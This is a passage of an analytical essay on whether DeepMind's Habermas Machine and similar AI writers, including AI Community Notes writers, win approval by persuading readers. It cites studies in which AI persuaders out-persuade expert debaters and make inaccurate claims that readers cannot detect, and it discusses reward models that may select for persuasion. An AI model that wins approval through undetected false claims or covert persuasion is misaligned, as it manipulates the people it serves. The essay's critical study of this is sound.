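If endorsement shifts by as much as position does, an average persuasive message could make up for a statement fitting people's views about 0.4 points less well. The argued statement in the example starts one point behind, so it would usually lose, with 4.4 against 5. A group statement is probably less persuasive than these messages, since it has to suit people on several sides. The statement about speed limits that Bakker and colleagues reproduce is 63 words long and contains almost no checkable facts.

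Selection adds even less. The reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points on Llama models, about 0.14 of a step on a seven-point scale, and by 0.63 points on commercial models, about 0.04 of a step. It did so by selecting directly for persuasion, turn after turn. Selecting for approval, which depends mostly on things other than persuasiveness, would presumably increase persuasion by less.

The argument from ratings can matter even if these numbers make it seem correct but unimportant, because the drafts in a simulated election are often very similar. When two drafts fit a reader's view equally well, even a small difference in persuasiveness can determine which one the reader prefers.

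As a rough calculation, suppose two statements fit equally well and a person's rating of each varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point. If one statement has a persuasive advantage of 0.4 points, it will get the higher rating about 61 per cent of the time. This falls to 54 per cent with an advantage of 0.14 points and 51 per cent with 0.04 points. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons could probably learn the first pattern, and perhaps the second, if the persuasive statements shared a recognizable feature. The third would be very hard to detect.

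The 2022 system was slightly better protected on this point than the Habermas Machine. A participant who likes two statements almost equally will often give them the same rating, and Bakker and colleagues removed such ties from the training data. The Habermas Machine's 2024 reward model learned from rankings, which record which statement came first even when the preference was slight.

Averages also hide differences between people. In an average condition of the persuasion experiments, conversations moved participants by 9.4 points overall but moved those who had initially disagreed with the stance by 15.2, partly because they had further to go. A mediator most needs the endorsement of people who start out in disagreement, so the average may understate how much a draft can gain by persuading them.

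### Whether the written opinion separates fit from influence

The participant's written opinion might seem to solve the problem, because it records her old view and the reward model can score the statement against it.

It could do so if its developers had trained it to. But they trained it to predict the rankings people gave after reading the statements. The written opinion helps with that by indicating which statements the person already agrees with, and it may also indicate which arguments will persuade her. Someone who opposes votes at 16 because teenagers are uninformed might respond well to a statement about political education, while someone who opposes it because her own party would lose seats might not. A model that learned both patterns would predict rankings better than one that learned only the first. So the written opinion improves predictions of fit but doesn't remove the shift,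 and it could even allow the machine to tailor its persuasion.

The persuasion experiments suggest that such tailoring has a limited effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and her written reasons, and gave others her age, education and political views as well. They also trained their reward model with this information. The persuasive effect was 8.5 points without personal information, and these methods together added an average of 0.43 points, with no single method adding more than one. If detailed personal information helps a system that is trying to persuade so little, a single paragraph of opinion probably adds very little to a mediator's power to persuade.

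There is also a practical reason to think the Habermas Machine's reward model learned mostly about fit. If a reader has just written that she opposes a policy, whether a statement supports that policy will usually explain more about her ranking than subtle differences in how well the statement is argued. A small model with limited training data is likely to learn the large, obvious pattern first.

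A direct test would take statements that fit readers' old views equally well and check whether the reward model gives higher scores to those that moved readers more. Tessler and colleagues have published the data from their experiments, so outside researchers could attempt a version of this test. It would be hard to attribute a change to one statement, because participants read several on each question and rated their position again only at the end of the session. Another approach would be to change the reward model so that it scores statements by how well they fit people's prior opinions.

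### More persuasive models in 2026

The estimates so far come from models available by early 2025, and the Habermas Machine's generator is older still. A new mediator would probably use a more capable model. Tessler and colleagues note that developers could build one by giving suitable instructions to an ordinary chatbot such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude.

These chatbots have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers told the models to argue by providing information, which had worked best in earlier research. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and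 could win up to £1,000.

The debaters moved people by 8.3 points out of 100, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had initially opposed the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the model, read its instructions and saw what it would have said in their place. This may have helped them a little, but the models still moved people by 4.1 points more.

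The models also influenced how much people donated. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, raised it by 21.3 pence.

A mediator built from these models might not be equally persuasive, because their advantage depended on how much they wrote. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted a model to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. But those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points, so short messages can be persuasive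 when they come in a series and each responds to what the person has just written. A group statement, by contrast, is a single text, and its readers can reply only by writing a critique.

Most of the effect also faded. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. An opinion shift that appears within an hour of reading a statement may therefore be real but mostly disappear within a year.

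The 2026 findings on accuracy are more worrying for a mediator. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. If readers cannot detect false claims, they will not give lower ratings to statements that contain them, and a reward model trained on those ratings will not learn to avoid them. Tessler and colleagues say that the Habermas Machine's original design deliberately set aside the quality of the information and concentrated on combining opinions fairly. Nothing would therefore stop a draft from winning people over with an impressive but false statistic unless a participant noticed the error and pointed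 it out in a critique.

A stronger generator might make the statements more persuasive while reducing how much selection adds. If advanced models write similar drafts, as the 2025 results suggest, choosing among sixteen of them will add little persuasiveness. But each draft may already be more persuasive than anything Chinchilla could write.

### Is it persuasion optimization?

People who would call the Habermas Machine a persuasion optimizer can point out that a system's incentives depend on its training data, not on its developers' intentions. The training data reward a statement equally for persuading readers and for fitting the views they already hold, and the simulated election then searches for the statements with the highest predicted reward. Tessler and colleagues write that AI should not "manipulate participants into agreement", but the score doesn't distinguish agreement reached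 through manipulation from any other agreement. Similarly, a salesman who keeps whichever pitch leaves customers most satisfied is learning to sell, even if he records their satisfaction and not their purchases.

An AI mediator optimized for approval has easier ways to gain it than persuasion. It can find a proposal that people on both sides already accept, drop a phrase that annoys someone, or say so little that nobody objects. A 200-word message written purely to persuade moves the average reader by less than half a step on a seven-point scale, and removing one unwelcome sentence may well raise a reader's rating of the statement by more than that. Tessler and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups might lead to "short, bland statements". Blandness is a fault in a mediator, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from a system that had learned to argue.

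The second argument is stronger on what to call the Habermas Machine, which is an approval optimizer. Persuasion optimization selects text for the change it causes, whereas the Habermas Machine would give its top score to a statement people approved of even if it changed no one's mind. The first argument is right that the machine's training can reward persuasion, so the developers' statement that they did not train it to be persuasive is accurate about their aim but too strong as a description of the incentive. For a single short statement, the available figures suggest that this incentive is weak compared with the incentive to write something people already agree with.

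That could change with a different design. Tessler and colleagues discuss adding an AI coach that would talk to participants one-to-one before the group convenes, and they acknowledge that building rapport this way adds risks of manipulation. If developers trained the coach on how much participants endorsed the final group statement, it would have many turns in which to change each person's mind, and its score would improve whenever it moved someone closer to the statement. The objective would still be approval, but in practice the coach would be very hard to distinguish from one trained to persuade.

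## Why people approve of the winning statements

People may endorse a group statement because it persuades them, matches what they already thought, is well written, or is too vague to reject. Google DeepMind's experiments separate some of these explanations, but the researchers did not design them to measure persuasion at the same time.

### Whose opinions went in

If the 2022 model had only learned to write sensible paragraphs that most British people would like, its statements would get high ratings from any group, whatever the members had written. Bakker and colleagues could test this because, for some statements, they had silently withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model and still had all five members rate the result.

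Members whose opinions the AI had received agreed with its statements more than members whose opinions were left out, by an average of 0.47 points on the seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points higher, which could be chance.

Both groups read the same text, so good writing cannot explain the gap in agreement. The gap probably understates how much it matters that a text fits the reader's view, since a person the researchers left out will often think much the same as someone they kept in. A simpler explanation than persuasion is that people agree more with a text that takes their view into account, which would also explain why they did not think it much better written. Persuasion might still contribute a little, because a text built partly from a member's own reasons may also be good at persuading her.

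Everyone in a group can agree with a statement even when the group is divided on the issue itself. In about half of the 2022 rounds, members were on different sides of the fixed position sentence. In 40.8 per cent of these divided rounds, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The researchers did not ask for positions again, so some members may have changed their minds. But nobody has to change their mind if the statement addresses matters on which the group was never divided, as the one about speed limits did when it called for stricter enforcement near schools.

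### Where a statement stands between its readers

For the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues measured fit from the texts themselves. They used a program called Sentence-T5 to turn each opinion and group statement into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They did the same for a pair of sentences on each question, one agreeing that the government should, say, raise taxes and one disagreeing. The line between these two points serves as a scale. If a and d are the embeddings of the agreeing and disagreeing sentences, and x is the embedding of any other text, its place on the scale is

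s(x) = (x − d) · (a − d) / |a − d|²

where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The disagreeing sentence scores 0 and the agreeing sentence scores 1.

On this measure, 96 per cent of the group statements fell between the most extreme opinions in their group. The researchers then treated each statement's score as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's scores, and estimated the weights. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the first statements, which matched its average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority's opinions averaged 0.8 on the scale and the minority's 0.2, the revision would move the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58. So the critiques gave the minority more influence than its share of the group, but a typical statement was still much closer to the majority's opinion.

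The scores only roughly measure what people think. They correlated with participants' position ratings at 0.64, so they account for about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings. They also reduce each text to a single number, so a careful compromise, a new proposal and a paragraph that commits the group to nothing could all score in the middle of the scale. One would therefore expect the 96 per cent figure from bland statements as well as from good ones. Tessler and colleagues themselves call the measure imperfect in their 2026 paper, because common ground often involves new ways of framing an issue that no average of the original opinions would capture.

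The embedding analysis provides little evidence about persuasion. A statement in the middle of a group's views still differs from what most members think, and its arguments could persuade them to move closer to it. The score does not show which arguments the statement includes, which objections it omits or whether its facts are right.

### The contest with human mediators

People might also endorse the machine's statements because they are well written. To compare them with human writing, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay, depending on how often the group preferred their statements. In each round, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the Habermas Machine, with no critique phase.

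Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's by 56 per cent to 44 per cent. The machine's statements had 36 per cent greater odds of a higher endorsement rating and 54 per cent greater odds of a higher quality rating. This advantage was clear but modest, and the human writers were amateurs who had only a few minutes to write.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 125.9 words against 105 for the human mediators', even though the researchers had run several pilot tests to find ways to get the mediators to write more. Length affected how participants ranked and rated the statements, but it was not the whole explanation, because the endorsement ratings still favoured the machine after the researchers controlled for length.

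A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the deliberation then judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's perspective and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing. The one-page summary at the front of the *Science* article nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. That may refer to the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a statement can be free of its author's views and still treat the group's views unfairly.

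The panel's judgements suggest that the machine beat the human mediators mainly by writing better and by representing the majority well. It could do both without changing anyone's mind. But clear, informative writing also makes an argument more convincing, so the contest doesn't measure how much of the extra endorsement came from persuasion. People's positions also converged in the rounds that the human mediators won, so any influence on opinions was probably not unique to the machine's writing.

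Bakker and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that "we do not know exactly why the statements are preferred". Their full system received more top marks for quality than the version without a selection step, so its statements might have been more sensible or better written. Or people might have rated whatever they agreed with as high quality. In that case, the researchers warned, confident or authoritative writers could gain extra influence over the consensus. The exclusion experiment suggests that people did not completely confuse agreement with quality, since leaving out an opinion lowered agreement ratings much more than quality ratings.

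### What critiques add

After participants had criticized the first winning statement and read a revision, they usually preferred the revision. It won 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the final choices in three separate sets of groups. The revision seems to have addressed their criticisms, but they might also have preferred it because they saw it last or because they had worked on it. Psychologists call the tendency to value something more after putting effort into it *effort justification*.

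Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment, with 245 people in 50 groups, to rule out these explanations. Participants wrote critiques as usual, then rated and ranked a mixture of statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had been given the critiques. They saw both kinds of statement at the same stage, after doing the same work. They still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, and the result held after the researchers controlled for length, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

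The machine could have raised participants' ratings in several ways. Suppose a participant objects that a statement in favour of free childcare does not address the cost. The machine could drop the proposal, limit it to poorer families, add a sentence acknowledging the cost, or add an argument that the scheme would pay for itself. The first three move the statement closer to her view, while the last tries to persuade her. Any of the four might raise her rating, and so might simply seeing her own point in the group's text.

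The embedding analysis suggests that people usually approved of the winning statements because the statements accommodated objections. On average, the revised statements moved towards the minority, which there would be no particular reason to expect if the machine mostly argued against objections. This evidence is indirect, because a statement can concede one point while arguing against another.

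### Too vague to reject

Tessler and colleagues warned about short, bland statements for groups much larger than five, but say that their own small groups got informative ones. The ratings support this, since a panel of outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, who were also trying to please everyone. The machine's statements were also longer, though a long paragraph can be bland if it keeps saying that both sides have good points.

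The exclusion experiment also provides evidence about vagueness, though Bakker and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. If a statement is too vague to reject, people should accept it whether or not the model has read their opinion. The gap of 0.47 points means the 2022 statements were specific enough for the people left out to notice. The same test could also be used with larger groups. If the gap disappeared when the model combined the opinions of several hundred people, the statements might be bland, but one opinion among hundreds would have little effect on even a very specific text.

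The pressure towards blandness depends on the aggregation rule and the size of the group. Suppose each member has a one-in-ten chance of disliking any given proposal, independently of everyone else. A statement with one proposal would please every member of a group of five 59 per cent of the time, but every member of a group of fifty only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A rule that protects the least satisfied member would therefore strongly favour empty statements in a large group. Under a majority rule such as the Schulze method, group size matters less, because about nine in ten members would still like the proposal. The number of proposals matters more, because with seven of them, fewer than half of the members would like every one, and a majority might prefer a statement that proposed nothing.

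Large groups tend to have more concerns to cover, so the two pressures are likely to occur together in practice. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 "tables" of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in two further steps. People could inspect the statement at every level, which would make omissions easier to spot. But each merger would again select for what most people could accept, so specific proposals might still be lost.

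Some statements that everyone endorses are neither vague nor persuasive. The statement "Most of us want more prison places, but two of us would rather spend the money on rehabilitation" is precise, and everyone in a divided group could endorse it as an accurate report of the group's views.

### Agreement on something false

A statement can also fit a group's opinions because it repeats the group's mistake. If all five members believe that a country spends a fifth of its budget on foreign aid when it spends far less, a statement that repeats this will match everyone's opinion, and nobody will object to it in a critique. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed group statement. Their virtual citizens' assembly also left out the expert testimony usual in such assemblies. Bakker and colleagues looked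 through the 2022 statements by hand and found them broadly accurate, but they warn that the model could produce false or misleading ones.

It is hard to measure how often this happens with questions such as whether to privatise the health service, where most of the disagreement is about values. Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, is a better place to look. Users write short notes, usually with links to sources, to correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X shows a note publicly only if people who normally disagree find it helpful.

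To find such notes, X's algorithm fits a simple model to the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous a particular rater is, and fᵤ and fₙ describe the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings. The note's score, iₙ, is high only when raters like the note more than their viewpoints would predict. X generally displays a note only if this score exceeds 0.4. This is a stricter test of common ground than the Habermas Machine's election, in which a bare majority can decide.

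*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) combined this system with a method much like the mediator's. Michiel Bakker, who worked on both DeepMind mediators, was one of the researchers. For each post, a language model wrote 100 candidate notes based on those users had already proposed. A second model, trained on 2.1 million ratings, predicted how a simulated jury of raters would respond to each candidate. The candidate with the highest predicted score across viewpoints was then chosen.

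In an experiment with 42 people and 100 posts, participants preferred the selected new note to the best existing one 75.2 per cent of the time. This figure may not apply to posts in general, because the researchers included only posts where their scoring model predicted that the new note would win. In a separate test of the selection step, people preferred the selected note to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5 per cent of the time. When both notes drew on the same existing notes, the figure was 59.1 per cent, though it was less certain because there were fewer comparisons. Selecting for predicted approval therefore seems to work partly by finding a better way to present the same information.

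Unlike the Habermas Machine, the system filtered out notes that were argumentative or speculative, contained broken links, or added links that nobody had proposed. About 8 per cent of candidates failed the link check, usually because the model had cut off part of an address and occasionally because it had made one up. The system did not check whether the linked sources supported the notes, which De and colleagues left to future work. Participants gave the selected notes higher ratings for their sources, but the experiment did not independently test whether the notes were true.

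### Training on the community's ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed going beyond selection by using predicted ratings from people with different viewpoints as the reward for training the writer. X has since deployed an AI writer that uses a version of Grok trained on what raters had previously found helpful, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. It writes several drafts, picks the most promising and discards those it predicts will fail. In June 2026, it wrote 52 per cent of the notes that reached helpful status and appeared publicly on X.

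The system compares screenshots of a post's images or video with screenshots of the cited sources. If a note claims that a photograph is old, the source must show the same photograph. Human raters then decide whether the note appears. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, evaluate the AI writer by how often raters find its notes helpful, how quickly it writes them and how much of the raters' time it uses. They do not report an independent check of the notes' accuracy, but they cite an earlier study of notes on Covid-19 vaccines in which 97 per cent were entirely accurate. That study suggests that cross-group approval can go together with accuracy, at least on a subject with plenty of authoritative evidence, but it appeared before X admitted AI writers.

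In another field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI notes higher, though the gap was smallest among right-leaning raters. The AI notes were also longer (35.8 words against 26.9) and cited more sources, which tended to be more reliable.

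Raters could attach tags to explain their ratings. The first two rows of the table show how often they used each tag for notes they rated at least somewhat helpful. The other rows show this for notes they rated unhelpful or only somewhat helpful.

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
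| Opinion or speculation | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

All of these differences are statistically reliable except the one for "incorrect". The AI notes did better on tone and sourcing, but critical raters called them incorrect about as often as they did human notes. This doesn't show that the two kinds were equally accurate, because the AI notes got fewer critical ratings to begin with and a rater who tags a note as incorrect may be mistaken. It does suggest that a writer can gain approval across political lines without a matching gain in perceived correctness. The AI writer's most distinctive fault was taking jokes, satire and personal opinions literally and correcting them, so even a polite, well-sourced note could be irrelevant.

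The contest between the Habermas Machine and human mediators shows a similar pattern. The AI text was again longer, and outside judges found it clearer and less influenced by its writer's opinion, but no fairer as a summary. In both settings, the AI writers gained most on qualities that readers could see at a glance. Checking a source or comparing a statement with five original opinions takes more work, and participants in the Habermas Machine's sessions cannot make that comparison because they never see one another's opinions.

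### Corrections from readers

Since February 2026, X has let contributors suggest changes to some AI-written notes, much as participants in a deliberation criticize a group statement, and the AI then revises the notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, examined 19,146 versions of these notes. The AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. People with different views generally found the notes more helpful after revision, and the largest gains followed suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. The suggestions weren't randomly assigned, so this is weaker causal evidence than the critique experiment, but it also suggests that people approve of revisions for their substance.

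Tessler and colleagues have proposed something similar for deliberation, with a side discussion in which participants challenge factual claims and an AI helps them find sources. This would only work with enough people who know or care enough to object. De, Slaughter and colleagues found that even on X, too few people took part, which was a major reason the collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone. A mediator's group has at most five members to spot a mistake, and the statement they check is based on their own opinions.

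## What would make a convergence of opinion genuine

Suppose five people deliberate about lowering the voting age, and two opponents both change their rating from "disagree" to "somewhat agree", but for different reasons. One had never considered that 16-year-olds with jobs can owe income tax. She thinks this matters and would say so to her friends next week. The other gathered from the wording of the group statement that everyone else was already in favour, and she didn't want to be the only one opposed.

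A convergence of opinion is *genuine* if people's views move closer because they weighed reasons or learned what others think, and if the change lasts and they would stand by it. The first woman probably meets this standard. The second is a harder case. Finding out that four sensible people disagree with you can be a good reason to think again, but only if they really do disagree, and her only evidence of that was the statement.

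### Seeking understanding or seeking an effect

Habermas's own theory can distinguish such cases. Suppose a man wants his upstairs neighbour to stop drumming at night. He could threaten to complain to the landlord, or offer her his parking space. If she then stops, she does so to avoid the complaint or get the space, and she may still think the request unreasonable. Habermas called this *strategic action*. Or he could explain that he starts work at five, and she could agree that people should be able to sleep at night. This is *communicative action*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, it succeeds when people freely agree that a goal is reasonable and deserves their cooperation.

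When the man explains himself, he commits to three claims: that he does start at five, that neighbours owe each other quiet at night, and that he means what he says and isn't just trying to drive her out of the building. Habermas called these *validity claims*, to truth, rightness and sincerity respectively. The neighbour can challenge any of them, and the man then owes her a reason.

Habermas thought strategic action was sometimes acceptable. Markets depend on it, and a complex society could not settle everything by deep agreement. But a bargain leaves both sides' opinions unchanged, so it isn't a convergence of opinion.

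Tessler and colleagues write that the theory of communicative action inspired the Habermas Machine, but the machine's goal of maximizing approval sounds strategic. The selection process doesn't separately check whether a draft's claims are true or right.

However, approval depends on the reader's judgement. If people mostly agree with claims they have good reason to accept, searching for statements they are predicted to agree with will tend to find such claims. The offer of a parking space has no such connection to reasons. A good committee chair also words a compromise with her colleagues' reactions in mind, and nobody accuses her of manipulating them. Selecting for approval is therefore about as trustworthy as the readers' judgement, which is a serious limitation when they cannot tell that a claim is false.

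Unlike the machine, the chair can defend what she wrote. If a colleague objects to a sentence, she might reply that the budget figures support it, and he might accept this. A participant who criticizes the machine's group statement gets a revised text, which may or may not include her point, but no explanation. For Habermas, people can regard an argument as strong only if they presume it has survived serious criticism and challenges to it have been answered. Redrafting a statement until nobody objects is a weaker test, because the machine may have removed the disputed sentence without answering the objection.

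It is also unclear who makes the claims in an AI-written group statement. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots do not qualify as communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what people write without reflecting on the norms they act on. If so, a draft that begins "We believe" is not anyone's sincere claim until the group's members adopt it.

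The selection step is therefore strategic in form, but the participants may still be communicating. They can write honest opinions, read the resulting statement critically and agree only with what they find reasonable. Whether they do depends on them and on the conditions of the session, not just on the selection method.

### Accepting without believing

The developers say that their machine finds "common ground", and they don't claim that it produces shared belief. The term comes from the philosophy of language. Stalnaker (2002) traces it to lectures by Paul Grice and uses it for the background information that people in a conversation presume they share.

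People only have to accept something, not believe it, to add it to the common ground. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define accepting something as treating it as true for some purpose, such as a conversation, whether or not one believes it. Two sisters planning their father's care might talk as though he will stay in his own house, because he insists on it, even though both doubt that he can. The assumption lets them get on with discussing stairlifts. If one of them later says "of course, he can't really stay there", she is withdrawing the assumption rather than changing her mind.

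Tessler and colleagues adopt this sense of the term and describe several forms of common ground. A statement might express shared values ("We believe ABC"). It might instead record a settled disagreement ("The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y"), which gives the members an agenda for a later discussion or vote. Members can also find common ground by endorsing a statement because the process was fair, which political theorists call *meta-consensus*.

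This modest goal makes the charge of persuasion less plausible, because a group can reach common ground without anyone changing their opinion.

But the definition fits poorly with statements that begin "We believe". A member who accepts such a statement only as a fair basis for discussion has endorsed more than she meant to. Another member may then read it, conclude that the rest of the group is convinced, and move towards a consensus that doesn't exist. Face to face, the second member might notice someone frowning, but in a caucus she has only the winning statement, which a majority rule can select against the wishes of two members out of five. A statement that reported the disagreement would give her much better evidence of what the others think.

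### Consensus as a target

The developers named their machine after Habermas because they took him to say that ideal deliberation leads to agreement. Palomo Hernández thinks they misunderstood him and points to a 2022 article in which Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". On this reading of Habermas, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to impose their positions, but they haven't failed if they still disagree at the end. Similarly, a jury has to try to reach a verdict, but it may have done its job well even if it can't reach one.

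Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine's design makes agreement a necessary outcome, so that a session without it counts as a failure. This is too strong, because the machine has to produce a text but nobody has to agree with it. In most of the divided rounds of the 2022 experiments, at least one member did not. The text could also describe the disagreement. His objection applies better to how the developers measure success. A group that came to understand exactly why it was divided, but disliked every statement it was offered, would get a low score.

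Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine treats people's preferences as fixed before deliberation and looks for the text that best satisfies them, whereas deliberation should let people consider what their preferences ought to be. This criticism is almost the reverse of the worry about persuasion, since a machine that only satisfied existing preferences should leave opinions unchanged. Yet he also attributes the changes of opinion in the experiments to the machine's "imposition of a potential agreement". The two criticisms are compatible if the machine changes people's minds without being designed to, but he gives no evidence of how much of the change came from imposition.

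He is more convincing about choices that the developers made before the participants wrote anything. The developers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate the questions from them, and removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. One of the examples asks whether it would be a good idea to "further increase taxes for corporations". He points out that "further" can imply that these taxes have already gone up a lot. He accepts that the machine could work just as well on questions chosen by the participants. But in the experiments, a group could have converged honestly, and for good reasons, on the answer to a question that none of its members would have asked.

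Palomo Hernández takes two requirements from Habermas. *Fallibility* means that people can always reopen an outcome, and *reflexivity* means that they can challenge anything, including the procedure itself. Tessler and colleagues have a reasonable reply on fallibility. They describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can criticize, revise or reject, and say that it is not intended to produce binding policies. Their reply doesn't cover reflexivity, because participants cannot reject the voting rule that selected a statement or the decision to aim for agreement.

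Volpe has related doubts about machines that generate consensus. He asks how morally inclusive the process is and what idea of rationality it assumes, and he sees a risk to people's practical autonomy, roughly their ability to decide for themselves what to do. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, takes Volpe to mean that people lose this autonomy when they cannot contest how a text represents them. This matters even if nobody changes their opinion. If a mediator says a group holds a view that one member never held, and she cannot correct it, she isn't a party to the agreement. Critiques partly remedy this, but participants cannot see which opinions a sentence came from, so they may not know whether it was meant to represent them.

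### People who never meet

Other critics think the process should not be called deliberation at all. Reber argues in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse* that systems like the "misnamed" Habermas Machine resemble a sophisticated survey more than genuine deliberation, and he calls the name one of the last misinterpretations of Habermas before his death. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the philosophy and ethics of technology, asks readers to imagine people in separate pods, making policy by interacting only with the machine. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind one another's positions, and that a process without them loses much of the benefit of deliberation.

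Sætra also points out that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect the people they disagreed with. People can endorse the same statement without respecting each other. Without evidence on respect, he writes, it is hard to know whether the machine encourages democratic engagement or only creates "the illusion of consensus".

Palomo Hernández goes further, claiming that participants' opinions cannot have changed through an exchange of arguments, because no such exchange took place. But people change their minds after reading books by people they will never meet, and a group statement can also convey one member's reason to another. It does so less reliably than a book, because the reader doesn't know whether the member who gave the reason would recognize it in the statement's wording.

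Tessler and colleagues answer some of these criticisms in their 2026 paper, arguing among other things that people in a caucus may be more frank. This is a good reply, because face-to-face groups also produce false convergence when people go along with a confident colleague without being persuaded. Separating the participants removes this source of false agreement, but creates another if they trust the mediator's account of the group too readily. Sætra suspects that they might, because people who see AI as neutral may examine its statements less critically.

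The developers also point out that deliberations have different purposes. Two communities recovering from a violent conflict need to build trust, while a committee agreeing on the text of a document may not. They say it is an empirical question whether an agreement can last without trust. They add that in-person meetings leave out people who are affected by a decision, and that a digital process could include far more of them. This is an argument for using AI mediators despite their faults, but it doesn't bear on whether a particular change of opinion is genuine.

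Participants in the experiments almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view, according to Tessler and colleagues. This is evidence against open coercion, but people cannot report an influence they didn't notice.

### Deliberative polling as a standard

Political scientists faced a similar problem long before AI mediators existed. An ordinary opinion poll records what people say when a stranger asks them about something they may never have thought about. James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. As *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes it, the organizers recruit a sample that represents the population in demographics and attitudes, and ask for the participants' opinions. The participants then learn about the issue, discuss it in small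 groups, and give their opinions again.

Fishkin calls the result the public's "considered judgement". He takes the change in opinion seriously because of the conditions that produced it. Participants get balanced briefing materials, so one side's facts do not dominate. They hear reasons from people who disagree with them and can reply. Since the sample is representative, an argument that matters to a minority in the population has a fair chance of coming up. The standard does not require opinions to converge, so the poll has still worked if people learn more and end up further apart.

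The Habermas Machine's experiments mostly did not meet these conditions. Only the virtual citizens' assembly used a representative sample, and participants got no briefing materials and could not answer one another. Unlike the Habermas Machine, the moderators of a deliberative poll mainly manage the discussion and make sure that everyone can speak. They don't write a position for the group, so participants have no official text to move towards.

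Deliberative polls have limits too, as Revel and Pénigaud explain. The considered judgement is hypothetical, since the wider public has not gone through the process. Participants also choose among options that somebody else wrote, and critics from sociology argue that answers to such questions depend partly on how the questions are framed. The same criticism applies to the fixed sentences in the Habermas Machine's surveys.

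Revel and Pénigaud also doubt that a group has a single existing will to measure. Polls, votes and AI summaries can all give reasonable but fallible representations of what people want, and different procedures will give different ones. They therefore recommend treating an AI system's output as guidance for the group, never as a binding decision. If they are right, finding agreement and creating it are less distinct than they seem, because every procedure partly shapes the agreement it reports. It then matters even more whether people reached that agreement under conditions they would accept.

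A deliberative poll could serve as a benchmark for an AI mediator's influence. Some people normally change their minds even under good conditions. Zaghouani, citing Fishkin's work, reports that about 70 per cent of participants change their views when they believe their voice matters. So the useful comparison is between a deliberation with the mediator and one without it, on the same question and with the same information.

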